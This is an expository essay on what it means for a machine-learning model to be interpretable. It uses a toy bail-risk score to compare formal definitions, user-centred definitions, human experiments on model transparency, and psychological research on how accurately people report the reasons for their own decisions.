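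In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) therefore add a second function, a filter that decides which inputs are realistic, and answer the three questions using only those inputs. This makes explanations more relevant but can make them much harder to compute. In their example, a decision tree classifies simple images as 0 or 1. If any pattern of pixels counts, a computer can find in polynomial time a sufficient reason from which no pixel can be dropped. If only pictures of those two digits count, the filter has to recognise them, which may take a large neural network, and the task becomes NP-hard. They also prove that, in general, explaining the model with the filter is at least as hard as answering the same kind of question about the filter.

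A simple model can therefore lose its advantage if its users want explanations that cover only realistic cases. The court could avoid this by writing a few rules about which facts go together, as in the example of the missed hearing, but nobody knows how to write such rules for images.

### Why a tree's path can mislead

The table also shows that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, which many people regard as the standard example of an interpretable model. The answers along the path that a case follows give a sufficient reason for the decision, but that reason can contain much more than it needs to.

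The small tree equivalent to the bail score has this fault. If a letter copied the 23-year-old's path through it, he would read that the court detained him because he had missed a hearing, had no other charge pending and was under 25. He might well think that having no other charge counted against him, but the missed hearing and his age were enough for detention whether or not he had another charge.

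*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses the rule "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" with the input 1, 0, 1, 1. A tree that tests the features in order starts with x₁ and, because it is 1, tests x₂ next. Since x₂ is 0, the first half of the rule fails, and the tree then tests x₃ and x₄, which are both 1. The path uses four features, although x₃ and x₄ alone are a sufficient reason for the output. If the rule has more such pairs and only the last one succeeds, the path can include every feature in the model, while the sufficient reason still has only two.

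Reordering the questions in a decision tree does not always remove redundant features from its paths. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva consider the rule "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ". A tree for this rule can stop at the first 1, but after each 0 it must test the remaining features. Whatever the order, some input has its only 1 in the feature tested last. The path for that input contains all m features, although the last one alone is enough to determine the output.

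Izza and colleagues measured how often this happens by training trees on a large collection of public datasets with two programs. One, sold by the company Interpretable AI, is designed to produce trees that people can understand. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in its trees contained at least one unnecessary feature, compared with 46.9 per cent for the other program. Rates varied widely between datasets; for Interpretable AI's program, the rate was 86 per cent on data about cars and 17 per cent on the COMPAS data. In published examples of trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small and accurate as possible, between 55 and 75 per cent of paths contained unnecessary features.

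Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, concludes that the built-in interpretability of trees and rule lists is a myth, if interpretability means giving short explanations with nothing superfluous. The conclusion depends on that definition. A path with redundant steps is still a true and complete record of how the tree reached its output, and a person can follow it even if a shorter explanation exists. But it would be a mistake to assume that every step counted towards the result.

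The fault can also be fixed quickly. A program can take the features on a path one at a time, check whether letting each one vary could change the output, and drop it if not. In the experiments, this took an average of 0.06 seconds for a whole tree from the company's program, which had taken about 70 seconds to learn each tree. The result is an irreducible reason, meaning that no other feature can be dropped from it. It may not be the shortest reason available, because finding that is still NP-hard, but a defendant probably cares more that his letter contains nothing irrelevant than that it is as short as possible.

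Exact definitions can also be used to test other kinds of explanation. Marques-Silva calculated exact Shapley values for a rule with four yes-or-no inputs. For the case he examined, the irreducible sufficient reasons are the first input with the second, and the second with the fourth. The third input appears in neither, yet its Shapley value is 0.083, while the fourth input's is 0. This does not make Shapley values wrong, since they measure average contributions, but it shows that an input with a value of 0 can still be relevant.

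Sufficient reasons don't show how a model reaches its output. Two decision trees that apply their tests in different orders but always give the same outputs have exactly the same sufficient reasons. The answers to the other two questions are also the same for both trees. A model's structure affects how long it takes to find these answers, but the answers describe only which output the model gives for each input. Someone who wants to know how the model works needs the path it follows from input to output.

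### Definitions by symmetry

Two proposals from 2026 include the user in the mathematical definition of interpretability. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions give no way to test whether a model is interpretable or to design one that is. They propose four conditions based on the idea of symmetry from geometry and physics, where a symmetry is a change that leaves some property the same.

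*Inference equivariance* requires the user to be able to predict the model's outputs. Let f be the model, g the user's mental model of it, and τ a translation from the model's codes into the user's terms, such as from "FTA = 1" to "missed a hearing". The condition is

τ(f(x)) = g(τ(x)) for every input x

An interpretable model should give the same result whether one runs the model and translates the output, or translates the input and lets the user work out the result. This requirement is close to simulatability. Barbiero and colleagues consider it necessary but not enough, partly because nobody could check it directly for a large model. Even forty yes-or-no facts have about a trillion combinations.

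*Information invariance* makes the check manageable by requiring the model to compress its input into a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output. If the decision depends on three yes-or-no facts out of 40, the user has to check only eight combinations. Most feature attributions fail this condition because they work with the original inputs and do not guarantee that a smaller summary exists.

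*Concept-closure invariance* requires the translation to preserve meaning. If the model has a variable called "violent offence", it must apply to the same cases that the user would call violent. A decision tree that works on the individual pixels of a mug shot fails this requirement, however small it is, because people have no concept that corresponds to the brightness of a particular pixel.

*Structural invariance* requires the model to be of a kind that the user can reason about. In the paper's example, a model gives a high output only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent this model, because if each input is enough to reach a threshold by itself, both together must reach it too. A researcher who also allows a bend in the function can represent it, so the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

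The example also shows a weakness in the framework. Most people understand "exactly one of the two" immediately, even if they know nothing about weighted sums, so a real student would probably have no trouble with the model. The framework assumes a set of functions that a user can reason about, and if that set is wrong, its conclusion about the model can be wrong too.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by an overlapping team, reduces the list to three conditions for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The first concerns the meaning of concepts and requires only that the model and user rank things in the same order. If the user thinks that one apple is larger than another, the model must agree, but the size of the difference does not matter. The second is that the output may depend only on concepts that the model and user share, so changing the background of a photograph must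 not change what the model identifies in it. The third is that the model may combine concepts only through functions that the user can handle, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions even if it is well defined.

Each condition becomes a quantity that measures how badly a model violates it, and developers can add these penalties to the error that training minimises. Suppose the user can reason only about straight lines. A straight line has the property that its value at any point c is the average of its values at equal distances on either side:

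f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

For the curve c², the right-hand side is too large by δ², and training can push that excess towards zero. Developers can also guarantee that a model meets the conditions by building them into its structure.

The third condition alone would allow a bail score that is a simple sum of points, even if a neural network sets new point values for each defendant using facts the judge never sees. The second condition rules this out because the score would depend on something other than the shared concepts.

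*The Standard Interpretable Model* reports that language models built on these principles perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models. The experiments show that a model can meet certain formal conditions without losing accuracy, but they support the broader conclusion only to the extent that those conditions capture what a person needs to understand a model. The paper says that different premises would give a different theory of interpretability, much as different postulates give different geometries.

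### Definitions by length

A third proposal from 2026 comes from physics. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler define interpretability as how well someone can understand or approximate a model's inner workings. They compare it to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line and has one free parameter, while a large neural network may take billions of numbers to write down.

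On this view, interpretability depends on a model's form, not on the data or what is known about its subject. Newton's law would be just as interpretable if gravity were much stronger. The paper reserves "explainability" for connecting a model to knowledge of its subject. For example, astronomers describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with simple formulas and know how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot say why the density follows that curve. Likewise, anyone can read the bail score's points without knowing why people who miss one hearing tend to miss another.

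Description length applies to any model, and it captures the sense that a three-line score is easier to take in than a million weights. As a definition, though, it has serious problems. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice we can only estimate it. More importantly, a short description can be hard to follow. Gambhir and colleagues compare deep networks to a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output is predictable in principle but not in practice. Such a generator may be only a few lines long, so by description length it would be among the most interpretable models.

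Besides the length of a model's description, the paper considers whether people have access to the model, whether its developers documented it, and whether others could reproduce it. It ranks proprietary models lowest. If a company kept the toy bail score secret, defendants could not interpret it, even though its description would be just as short. The paper also calls its ranking subjective, since users decide what they can interpret. So although this definition starts from a model's structure, it also depends on people.

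### What a definition without a person can capture

A mathematical definition can establish useful facts even if it doesn't refer to people. The missed hearing and the pending charge suffice for detention no matter who reads the explanation, and a defendant's lawyer can check this without knowing any psychology. Hardness results also limit people as well as computers. If no efficient method can find the smallest sufficient reason for every large network, a person working by hand won't have one either, and training the person or improving the display won't change that.

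A question about a model can be easy for a computer to answer even when the answer is useless to a person. For a linear score with 500 inputs, the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision, may contain 200 of them. A computer would find that set almost instantly, so if interpretability were measured by how easily a computer can answer this question, the score would rate as highly as one with three inputs.

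A purely mathematical definition also does not account for what a model's inputs mean. Replacing the labels "missed hearing", "pending charge" and "under 25" with "x₁", "x₂" and "x₃" changes neither the answers to the three questions nor the difficulty of finding them, and it barely changes the length of the formula. But a judge who saw only the new labels could no longer tell that the missed hearing was due to a stay in hospital, or object that a court should not hold youth against anyone.

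Some researchers conclude that interpretability will never have a universal mathematical definition, because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions refer to a user explicitly, so the same definition can apply to everyone even if a model is interpretable to one user and not another. The reply is fair, but the symmetry definitions assume that someone already knows which concepts the user has and which functions she can reason about. Before a court could use them to certify a bail score, it would have to test its own judges and clerks to find this out.

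## Is a model interpretable only to a particular person for a particular purpose?

Many researchers include the user in the definition of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* defines it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". On this view, whether the bail score is interpretable depends on its readers as well as its arithmetic. A judge may follow the points at a glance, while a defendant who reads little English cannot.

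### Definitions based on understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from gaps in how a problem is stated, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers may not know exactly where a missile is, but they can calculate how far off their estimate is likely to be. They cannot do that for something they left out of the problem, but an explanation gives someone a chance to notice the omission. For example, a system designed to control cholesterol may recommend a drug that patients will soon stop taking, because its developers never included that risk in its objective. Similarly, a score that predicts missed hearings does not account for the job a defendant may lose while he is in jail.

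The explanation people need depends on who they are and what information they lack. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that needs vary with how much time people have, how well they know the task, and whether they want to understand one decision or a general pattern. A judge with a few minutes per case cannot use the same explanation as a researcher who can study the score for a week.

Miller, whose definition also refers to an observer, draws on research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect a few relevant causes, suited to what they already know. A judge who asks why detention was recommended probably means "rather than release", so "he missed a hearing" is more useful to her than a list of every input. According to *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart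 and Räz, 2022), one of Miller's aims was to stop research from depending on computer scientists' intuitions about good explanations. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) argues that not all explanations involve such a contrast. For example, a developer who asks how a network stores what it has learned may have no alternative in mind.

### Explaining a network and understanding it

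Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether an explanation has to be understandable. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) say in *What is Interpretability?* that it does not, and conclude that neural networks are already explainable. On one classic account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. The paper applies this account to a network that sorts mammograms by breast density. One can deduce the network's result for an image from its weights, the image's pixel values and the rule that it chooses the most probable category. In the same way, the clerk's 14,100 multiplications explain why the court's network returned 31 per cent.

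Adding premises to a deduction makes it harder to follow, but it remains a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues argue that explanations citing statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms likewise remain explanations when they become more complex. Complexity makes them harder to understand, and understanding depends on the person, so an engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist can't.

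"What is Interpretability?" defines interpretation as something people do to one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. For someone who will only ever enter positive numbers, "it returns the number you put in" explains every output they will see. This explanation is local because it covers only some of the outputs covered by the original explanation, "it returns the absolute value". LIME's explanations are local in the same sense.

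Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting arbitrary, because computer scientists who work on interpretability usually want to understand a model, not to simplify an explanation they already have. Beisbart and Räz would therefore treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms and define both through understanding. The philosopher Prasetya raises a further objection, arguing that complexity does weaken explanations that work by bringing many phenomena under a few patterns. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply to Prasetya in *Interpretability and Unification*.

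The choice of word matters little to a court, because nobody can use the full derivation of the 31 per cent, even though it exists. The account's requirement that an interpretation have a definite relation to a fuller explanation is more useful. If a letter says that a missed hearing added 11 percentage points, somebody should be able to say whether that figure is exact or approximate, and which files it holds for.

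### Engineers, users and the people affected

In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that intelligibility, their term for interpretability, explainability and similar properties, has no value apart from people's goals. Someone who cares only about accuracy, and can get it from a black box, has no reason to ask for intelligibility. Zhou and Danks divide everyone else into three groups by their goals, and hold that each group needs a different kind of information.

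People affected by a system usually control at most some of its inputs, so they need to know how different inputs would have changed the result, not how the system calculates it. Someone can know that a program returns x² − y² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x + y by x − y. Even for a deep network, engineers can show people how different inputs would have changed the result by running the network on altered inputs.

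Users, such as the judge, need to know what the system is for and when it works. The judge should know, for example, that the bail score predicts missed hearings and not violence, and whether its developers tested it on people like the defendant. Much of this should already be in the design documents. Engineers need to understand the system's internal process well enough to change it. Zhou and Danks thought this was almost never possible for deep networks with the methods available in 2020.

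Keeping a model's inner process secret could harm a defendant who gets an extra point because of a coding error, since he may need an expert to inspect the software. Zhou and Danks say companies can keep this process secret from everyone except engineers, because nobody else needs it. But they classify people by their goals rather than their jobs, so a defendant with this aim belongs among the engineers.

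They also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps people reach their goals. A simplified description of the score may serve a judge well if it is wrong only about cases that never reach her court. Beisbart and Räz see a dilemma here, since a true explanation of a deep network may be too complicated to use, and a usable one may be false. One solution is to require explanations to be true but let people gain understanding from a simplified model if they know where it is wrong. That condition matters most to defendants, because a simplification that works for nearly all of a judge's cases may be wrong about the defendant whose liberty is at stake.

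Research designed for separate audiences can miss knowledge that would be useful to several of them. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues for studying a network's functional organisation as biologists study an organism, by identifying its working parts and experimenting on them. This takes more time and labour than building a tool for one kind of user, but could give a more complete understanding. Researchers would still have to present that understanding in a form people could use. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, hold that no single solution will suit everyone.

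### Could people do without the concept?

If interpretability matters only because it serves other goals, perhaps people should pursue those goals directly. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that the term has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a proposed formal definition captures it. She also thinks that people who call opacity the problem mistake one possible solution, interpretability, for the problem itself. A court that worries about discrimination can compare results across racial groups and correct the differences without understanding the model. To decide whether it is justified in relying on a score, it can check how reliable the score's predictions have been. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, points out that Krishnan does not insist that people abandon the concept.

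Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be useful like money, which is only a means but serves so many ends that people have good reason to want it before they decide what to buy. The comparison would be more convincing if one kind of understanding served every end, but a letter that helps a defendant see what to dispute may not help an engineer repair the software.

Individual mistakes are a bigger problem for Krishnan's argument. Suppose a man's file wrongly includes a hearing that someone else missed. Comparing error rates between groups will not reveal this. To find the mistake and tell whether it matters, the man needs to know which facts went into his score and how they affected it.

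The philosopher Robbins argues that explanations are useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable, and that such a person could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to list them in advance. Most people can tell whether someone drives well, but could not write down rules for driving. A judge might likewise see that a stay in hospital excuses a missed hearing, even though she could not list every good excuse.

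In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that an accurate model need not lead to accurate decisions, because people usually make the final decision and may use the model's advice badly. He describes an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases.

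People can also rely on a system too much. In another study Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate system, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman concludes that people may use opaque systems for high-stakes decisions if they can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output.

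These studies are good evidence that accuracy alone is not enough, but they tested advice, not explanations. People might ignore or overuse a system just as much if they understood it. To find out, researchers have to vary how much of a model people can see while keeping its predictions the same.

### Three ways to test interpretability

Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers often assume they will know an interpretable model when they see one. They propose three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use.

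In *application-grounded evaluation*, the people who will use a model do the real task, or part of it. For the bail score, judges would decide real or realistic cases with and without the breakdown of points, and researchers would count their mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with how well people do when another person explains the case to them. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test how well the system serves its purpose.

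*Human-grounded evaluation* uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. When choosing between explanations, participants may favor the one that sounds more plausible, but a prediction task can reveal that a participant misunderstands the model even when she is sure she understands it.

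*Functionally grounded evaluation* involves no people. Researchers measure a substitute for understanding, such as the number of questions in a decision tree or how hard it is to compute a sufficient reason. This makes sense once experiments have shown that people do better with models that score well on the substitute. Without such experiments, researchers may optimise a number unrelated to understanding.

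### An experiment with apartment prices

Different human tests can give different results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, registering their hypotheses before each one. They treat interpretability as something researchers cannot observe directly but can study by changing features of a model that are supposed to affect it, then measuring what people are able to do.

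In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Some had help from a linear model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others from one that used eight. Half of each group saw how much each feature added to the price, and the other half saw only the predicted price. A fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same apartments with the same eight facts about each, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference between the groups that had a model must have come from how the researchers presented it.

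As the researchers had expected, people who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, but they did not follow their model's predictions any more closely. Following them more closely would have helped, because with ordinary apartments, people who had a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

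The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced these apartments far too high. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the models, but in a later analysis the participants who saw the workings made less accurate estimates. Participants with no model did better than those who had one.

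A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced much the same results, so unfamiliarity with New York prices did not explain them. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

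where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the revised one and m the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the transparent two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. It made no significant difference either when the researchers presented the opaque model's predictions as those of a human expert. This time, people who saw the workings were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

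Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the odd apartments, and that making an estimate beforehand had drawn their attention back. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the model's workings again did worse when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one. This fits information overload but does not prove it, because a warning would help people who had missed the extra bathrooms for any reason.

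The participants were lay people doing a short task for a few dollars, and the models were linear. Judges who know their work well, or people using decision trees, might behave differently. Still, the experiments show that people who can predict a model's output do not always notice when it is wrong.

They also include an example of transparency working well. The researchers could design the misleading apartments because they could read the models' weights and see that bathrooms counted for too much. Finding that weakness in a black box would have taken more work. But seeing the same weights made it harder for users to notice the weakness's effects.

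### Specifying what is claimed

Calling the two-feature model "interpretable" without saying for what would hide these differences. A more exact statement, which can be called a specified claim, names the person, the question to be answered, how the answer will be used, and how success will be tested. This definition combines several proposals and is not an established one. Zhou and Danks link interpretability to people's goals, Krishnan demands that the purpose be stated, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, like Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, insist on testing.

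"The bail score is interpretable" then becomes at least three claims:

| Person | Question | Use of the answer | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Which recorded facts led to the recommendation, and would correcting one change it? | Deciding what to dispute at the hearing | Lay people read letters with planted errors, and nearly all find the errors that would change the result |
| Judge | Does this case have a feature that the score ignores or misreads? | Deciding when to depart from the recommendation | Judges who see the points reject more mistaken recommendations than judges who see only the result, without rejecting more sound ones |
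| Auditor | Which rule in the score causes errors, and for whom? | Correcting or withdrawing the score | Auditors who see the weights find more planted faults than auditors who can only run the score |

The defendant's claim is likely to hold if his letter lists the facts, the points and the threshold, because he can then work out whether correcting a mistake would change the recommendation. Publishing the weights would not be enough, because he also needs to know what the court recorded about him. The claim might also hold for the neural network if the court let him submit corrections and reran the network with them, so it does not necessarily require a simple model.

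The judge's claim is more doubtful, even though she can do the sum in her head. If she behaves like the participants who saw how the price model worked, she may accept the 3 points and overlook the discharge letter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own prediction before they see the model's, and warning them about unusual cases. The court could try both, but an automatic warning would miss the hospital stay unless someone had recorded it in a form the software could read.

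An auditor should benefit most from seeing the weights, much as the researchers did with the price model. But she also needs data on what happened to past defendants, because she can't tell from the weights how often the score is wrong for each racial group. Krishnan is right that measuring these error rates requires no interpretation.

### Can anyone still compare models?

Beisbart and Räz separate what people care about from whether a model provides it. A judge and an auditor may rank the same questions differently, but whether a model allows either of them to answer a particular question is a matter of fact. This distinction is their answer to the worry that nobody can say whether one model is more interpretable than another if each claim of interpretability has its own person and purpose. Another worry is that a company could advertise only the claims that its product satisfies.

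Researchers can therefore compare models by keeping the person, question, use and test the same, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. Some standards do not depend on the audience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. For example, a letter that lists youth as adding 2 points when it added 1 is wrong for any reader.

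If one model does at least as well as another on every claim that matters, and better on some, people can reasonably call it more interpretable without qualification. However, the results will often conflict. The transparent price model was easier to predict than the black box, but its users were worse at catching a serious mistake. To combine the two results into one score, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each ability, and a court and a property website would probably decide differently.

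A more practical problem is that results from one group may not apply to another. Law students might find errors in a letter that most defendants would miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose collecting results in a large table, with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, then looking for task features that predict which methods work. If time pressure mattered more than the subject, for example, a study of emergency doctors could help a court choose how to present its score. Each cell requires an experiment with real users, so they suggest using cheaper studies with lay people to find which features are worth testing.

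Selective advertising is easier to prevent. A court can write the claims itself before it looks at any product, and choose tests based on the mistakes it most needs its judges to catch. It could then reject a company that has shown only that judges can add up the points.

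## How well do people know why they decided as they did?

When a judge orders detention and writes that the defendant is a flight risk, her note is a self-report, an account of what caused her own decision. If she could observe those causes directly, her note would be better evidence than any explanation LIME can produce for a network. Psychologists test self-reports by independently finding out what influenced a decision and comparing that with what the person says. Self-reports are accurate for some decisions and very inaccurate for others.

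### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have made a difference when asked about it directly. The researchers found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.

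Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a decision by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. They might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its knit or weave, but not for its place on a table, because position doesn't seem a plausible reason. Such an explanation will be right whenever the plausible cause is the real one, but an outsider with the same ideas about causes should be right just as often.

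The paper also reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this prediction. Participants read the file of a woman applying to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how the factors would influence such ratings. The researchers measured each factor's true effect as the difference between the average ratings with and without it.

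The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The test is sensible, but they applied it crudely. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, and an average can hide individuals who knew what had influenced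 them.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that even correct reports do not come from introspection, but they claim less for the experiments in their paper, which people often cite as proof that introspection is untrustworthy. They accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also say they picked influences they expected people to get wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Above all, they accept that their studies cannot show that people could *never* report accurately. To show that, researchers would have to interrupt people in the middle of a decision, warn them to pay attention to their own thinking, or coach them in introspection.

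*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the stocking case, argues that sceptics have misread it in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself. They also confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it afterwards. A shopper may correctly remember feeling each pair in turn and settling on the last, yet have no idea why the last pair seemed best. This distinction weakens the case against introspection, but it hardly helps a defendant who wants to know what made the judge see him as a flight risk, because on this view introspection isn't meant to reveal such causes.

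In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated a stranger failure, which they named choice blindness. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice most of these swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's reasons for a decision. The reasons they gave on the ordinary trials may still have been true, but the experiment shows that someone can explain a decision fluently and sincerely without knowing what caused it.

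### A hundred homes to rent

Recent evidence is much more favorable to self-reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the first two, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which method they had used to choose. A third study did the same with real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

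To find out how people had really chosen, the researchers fitted models to the choices. The classical model gives each option a value

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is the level of one attribute and each w is the weight the person puts on it. The option with the higher value should usually win. If someone keeps taking the larger home even when the kitchen is worse and the road busier, only a large weight on size will reproduce her choices. Other models represent short cuts, such as looking only at the attribute that matters most. The researchers calculated how probable each method was for each person, given the choices, and they checked the procedure on simulated decision-makers whose weights and methods they knew. Only 40 per cent of participants used the classical method. Older studies had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked people down for correctly reporting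 a short cut.

In the two studies of homes, the correlation between a person's reported weights and the fitted ones averaged 0.80 and 0.86. For films it averaged 0.57. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People described their method less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it completely right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

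Morris and colleagues then compared participants' accounts of their own choices with observers' guesses, a test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. In the last two studies, about 400 observers each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights and the method, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The participants did better, even without a bonus. Their reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films.

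These results surprised people in the field. In a separate survey, 147 decision scientists read a description of the experiment on homes and predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three of them predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. The experts' average prediction for the choice of method, 36 per cent, was almost exactly right.

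Morris and colleagues think that the participants' advantage probably came from direct introspection, but it may have come from knowing their own habits. Someone who has turned down flats on busy roads for years doesn't need to observe her thoughts to know that traffic matters to her. The researchers found that observers similar in age, race and background to the person they were judging did no better than others, but such similarity is a poor guide to individual taste. The difference between introspection and knowledge of habits would matter in court, because a judge who knows only her habits can describe how she usually decides but may not notice when something unusual influenced her decision.

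The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the newer studies knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, a condition Nisbett and Wilson said they had not tested. They could see all nine attributes, each was a respectable reason for a choice, and the questions afterwards named each one. A habit of picking whichever home appeared on the right would not have shown up in any of the nine weights. People can therefore judge accurately how much the facts they are weighing matter relative to each other, yet be unaware of an influence that is not on the list.

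Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No trait the researchers measured explained the differences, including how introspective people said they were, so a court could not identify the reliable judges by asking them.

### Estimating a doctor's weights

Professionals might understand their own decisions better than people choosing films do, since they make the same kind of decision repeatedly and have to defend it. Psychologists usually study professionals' decisions with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the facts to the decisions a person made over many cases. Training fits a risk score in much the same way, but to what defendants went on to do.

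Suppose a judge rates how strongly she favours detention on a scale from 0 to 100. If her ratings average 60 for defendants who have missed a hearing and 35 for those who have not, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the weight for a missed hearing is 25.

In real files, defendants who differ in one fact usually differ in others too. If most defendants who miss hearings also have pending charges, it is hard to tell from a regression which of the two facts influenced the judge. Researchers therefore prefer invented cases, in which they can vary the facts almost independently. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, gave British general practitioners 130 imaginary patients described by 13 facts, including cholesterol level, smoking, weight and occupation, and kept every correlation between two facts below 0.20. The doctors said how likely they were to prescribe a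 cholesterol-lowering drug for each patient. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 10 how much each fact had influenced their decisions.

On average, only about four facts detectably influenced a doctor's decisions. The doctors' ratings agreed moderately well with the regression weights, but they overrated the importance of certain facts. Their accounts of how they decided were also more alike than how they actually decided, as would be expected if the accounts drew partly on a shared idea of good practice.

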